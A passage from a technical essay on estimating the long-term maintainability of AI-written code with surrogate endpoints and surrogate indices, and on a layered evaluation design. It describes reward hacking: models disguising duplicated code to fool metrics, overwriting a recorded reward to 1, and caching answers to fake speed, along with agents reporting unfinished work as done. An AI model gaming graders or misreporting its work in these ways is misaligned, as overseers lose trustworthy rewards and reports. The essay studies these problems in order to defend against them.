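where m is the number of results per repository and ρ is the correlation between them. With 40 results per repository and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 2.95, and 500 pairs become almost 1,500. The actual penalty can be much smaller. The 1,996 pairs came from 50 repositories, about 40 each, yet the published interval for the 14-point loss is only about 11% wider than independent pairs would give. That corresponds to roughly a fifth more pairs. The penalty is probably larger for unpaired designs that use different repositories in each arm, because there the difficulty of a repository doesn't cancel out.

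Human trials are harder to pair, because a developer who has added Norway to one version of the shipping function knows what to look for in the other. Each version therefore needs its own developer.

### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Even a large paired experiment measures later changes in a test setting, not six months of real maintenance. Medical researchers have a similar problem when they test a cancer drug. It can take years to find out whether patients live longer, so they often measure something earlier, such as tumour size. An early measure that replaces the outcome of interest is called a surrogate endpoint.

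In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a criterion for a valid surrogate. As *Informed decision‐making*, a review of surrogate methods, explains, a test for an effect on the surrogate must also be a valid test for an effect on the true outcome. The main condition is that the surrogate captures everything the treatment does to the outcome:

P(Y | S, W) = P(Y | S)

Here Y is the true outcome, S is the surrogate and W is the treatment. Once S is known, knowing W doesn't improve the prediction of Y. For code, W could be which of two models wrote a patch, S a set of quick measures, and Y the hours of maintenance over the next six months. Patches with the same quick scores should then need the same amount of maintenance on average, whichever model wrote them.

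*Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression* shows how researchers check this in practice. It tests whether relapses in the first year of treatment for multiple sclerosis can replace the progression of disability at two years. There are four conditions:

1. The treatment improves the true outcome.
2. The treatment improves the surrogate.
3. The surrogate and the outcome are correlated.
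4. The treatment no longer has a significant effect on the outcome after adjustment for the surrogate.

The fourth condition is the weakest in practice, because a small study may find no significant effect simply for lack of data. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls the criterion a very high and probably unrealistic standard, and *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* describes it as conceptually important but of limited practical use. Code could violate the criterion if one model writes misleading documentation, which makes later developers lose time even though the tests, the duplication score and perhaps the review look the same.

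### Combining several quick measures

One quick measure rarely captures everything, so Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several. Their method uses two sets of data. In the first, researchers know the short-term measures and the long-term outcome, but not the treatment. In the second, an experiment, they know the treatment and the short-term measures but not yet the outcome. The surrogate index is the outcome that the first dataset predicts from the short-term measures:

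index(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

X stands for facts that the treatment can't affect, such as the size of the project before the patch. The estimated long-term effect is the average index in the treated group minus the average in the control group, adjusted for differences in X.

The method needs three assumptions. The first is that treatment is unconfounded, which random assignment guarantees. If a company gives its new model only the easy tasks, the quick scores will look better because the tasks were easier. The second, surrogacy, is Prentice's condition applied to the whole set of measures. The third, comparability, means that the same scores predict the same outcome in both datasets.

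Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme in California with nine years of employment records. They set aside the long-term results from one site, Riverside, and built an index from three other sites. Using employment, earnings and benefit records from the first six quarters, they came close to the nine-year effect on employment, with a standard error 35% smaller than with the actual long-term data. They note that surrogacy cannot be tested when no dataset contains the treatment, the surrogates and the outcome together. They recommend building a library of indices that have matched long-term results in several studies.

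Online platforms have more experience with this problem than software researchers do. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared a surrogate index's predictions from 14 days of Netflix data with effects measured at day 63. The statistical conclusions agreed about 95% of the time, but the index identified only 79% of the changes that the 63-day results supported launching, or 65% by another count. High agreement is easy to reach when few changes work. If 10% of changes deserve a launch and an index finds 65% of them with no false alarms, it agrees with the long-term result in 96.5% of cases but misses 35% of the good changes.

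*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop with 26 experts from platforms and universities. The participants thought short-term and long-term effects rarely have opposite signs, but named content quality as an exception. For instance, when Facebook sent people only relevant notifications, the time they spent on the site fell at first, but after a year it was higher than in the control group. Maintainability may be similar, because good structure often takes extra work up front.

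The workshop's most useful finding for code is that an early version of the long-term outcome is often hard to beat as a predictor. For maintenance effort, the early version would be the effort of the first few later changes, which agents can simulate immediately. The participants also agreed that nobody can validate an index without at least some long-term experiments, and that an index works best for the kind of change it was developed from. Learning the weights from experiments alone requires at least as many long-term experiments as the index has measures.

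### An invented example for code

Suppose a company has followed several hundred past patches for six months. After one week, it recorded the number of regressions, a review score from 0 to 10, and the percentage of duplicated lines. A regression on the hours of maintenance over the six months gives

predicted hours = 10 + 4 × regressions − 1 × review score + 0.2 × duplication

The company then assigns new tasks at random to its old model and a new one, and measures the patches after a week.

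| Average after one week | Old model | New model | Predicted change in hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressions per patch | 0.8 | 0.5 | 4 × (−0.3) = −1.2 |
| Review score | 6 | 7 | −1 × 1 = −1.0 |
| Duplicated lines | 15% | 10% | 0.2 × (−5) = −1.0 |
| Predicted hours | 10.2 | 7.0 | −3.2 |

The index predicts that each of the new model's patches will save 3.2 hours over six months, and the company has this estimate after a week.

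The estimate could be wrong even with random assignment. Strong teams may write little duplicated code and finish later changes quickly. The regression on past patches then attributes savings to low duplication when they come from the team. This can lead to the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves the short-term measure but worsens the long-term outcome. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) and *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) develop corrections for such hidden causes. A more direct remedy is to learn the weights from experiments that randomly vary the code.

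Quick measures also may not be comparable across models, because the same signal can mean different things for each. One of the easiest signals to collect is the agent's own report that its work is complete. Zeng and colleagues found that steps that an agent reported as finished, without naming a shortcoming, still failed 26% of the time for Claude Opus 5.5 and 82% for Grok 4.7. An index fitted to one of these models would be badly wrong for the other.

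### What happens when the index becomes the reward

Now suppose the company uses the index as a reward and trains the new model to minimise the predicted hours.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Regressions per patch | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Review score | 7 | 9 |
| Duplicated lines | 10% | 2% |
| Predicted hours | 7.0 | 2.2 |
| Actual hours | 7.0 | 8.8 |

The drop in regressions is real and saves 1.2 hours. The review score has gone up because the model writes longer and more confident explanations, which don't save any time. Measured duplication has fallen because the model now makes its copies look different from each other, like the three versions of the country rule earlier, and the copies that developers miss add 3 hours. The actual effort is 7.0 − 1.2 + 3.0 = 8.8 hours, so the patches have become harder to maintain even though the index has improved a lot.

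This is Goodhart's law, and it violates two of the three assumptions. Comparability fails because a duplication score of 2% no longer means what it meant in the old data. Surrogacy fails because training has also changed the code in ways that affect later work but not the quick measures. Random assignment can't fix either problem. The company could refit the formula, but it would need another six months of data, and the model could learn to exploit the new formula too.

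Sigerson and colleagues describe the same failure on online platforms. Suppose that in past experiments, people active on day 7 tended to be active on day 60 too. A team that sends a notification every seven days can raise day-7 activity without changing day-60 activity.

Acting on an index doesn't always make it unreliable. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) reports a success in which a company used an index to decide how to treat different customers. Estimates from the index were indistinguishable from those based on actual 18-month revenue after the first month of data, while policies that optimised short-term revenue directly did not detectably beat the status quo. But a policy that chooses among a few prepared options has little room to exploit an index, whereas a model in training can write any code.

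### A layered design

A practical design would use cheap measures often and expensive ones rarely, and keep the most trustworthy measure out of training. The earlier training run, for example, had 44,800 rollouts, eight for each of 5,600 tasks.

Every rollout gets a cheap check that starts with tests, including tests of earlier behaviour. A patch that fails them gets no credit for quality. An AI judge then grades the passing patches against a short checklist, and the grade slightly adjusts the reward. At the prices Raghavendra and colleagues report, 5,600 checklists cost $1,400 and 44,800 gradings cost about $130.

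The model's developers simulate maintenance on a sample of patches. For each of 500 tasks, they pick two passing patches, one with a high quick score and one with a low score. A fresh agent from another company attempts the same three later tasks on both patches. If the patches with high scores don't lead to more successes, the developers change the checklist or remove it from the reward. At SlopCodeBench's prices, the 3,000 later tasks cost between $600 and $9,500, while ten later tasks for every rollout would cost between $90,000 and $1.4 million.

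The later requests should come from the projects' own histories, because the changes recorded there often include tests. Writing 1,500 new requests by hand at an hour each would add $150,000.

The last layer is a delayed audit. The model writes the same 40 programs before and after training. Over the next six months, paid developers make five changes to each program without knowing which version of the model wrote it, and every developer works on programs from both versions. At 2.5 hours each, the 400 changes take 1,000 hours and cost $100,000. The results are used only to judge whether the two faster layers can be trusted in the next run, and never to set the reward or choose training data.

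The whole design costs roughly $102,000 to $111,000 on top of the training itself, and the audit accounts for at least 90% of that. Even so, the audit is small. The number of pairs it needs is

pairs = 7.84 × (s / d)²

where s is the standard deviation of the difference within a pair. If s is 50% of the average effort, 40 pairs can reliably detect a difference of about 22%. The audit would catch a disaster like the one in the worked example, where effort rises by 26%, but would probably miss a 10% increase.

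The middle layer also becomes less sensitive if the developers spread its 500 pairs over seven stages of training to catch problems early. Each stage then gets about 70 pairs, enough to detect only a difference of at least about 14 points. The agents that do the simulated maintenance may share habits with the model in training, so they may easily find disguised copies that human developers would miss. In that case, only the audit would reveal the harm.

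Both faster layers run code that the model wrote, so the model may learn to attack the grading. Zeng and colleagues tried this on early versions of their tests. In one attack, a background process changed the recorded reward to 1. In another, an encryption program stored its earlier answers and appeared to run 194 times faster, compared with 38 times for the reference solution. They blocked both attacks, but a training run would search for such weaknesses much more persistently than a few researchers can.

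Because the audit takes six months, its results are evidence about the training method rather than the current model. They apply to the next run only if the tasks are similar and the model exploits the reward in a similar way.

Keeping the audit out of the reward also doesn't fully protect it. Suppose a company audits ten equally good training runs and keeps the one with the best result. With 40 pairs and the same variation as before, the standard error is about 8%, so the best of the ten results would look about 12% better than average by luck alone. To check whether the advantage is real, the company would have to repeat the audit on new programs, which would take another $100,000 and six months.
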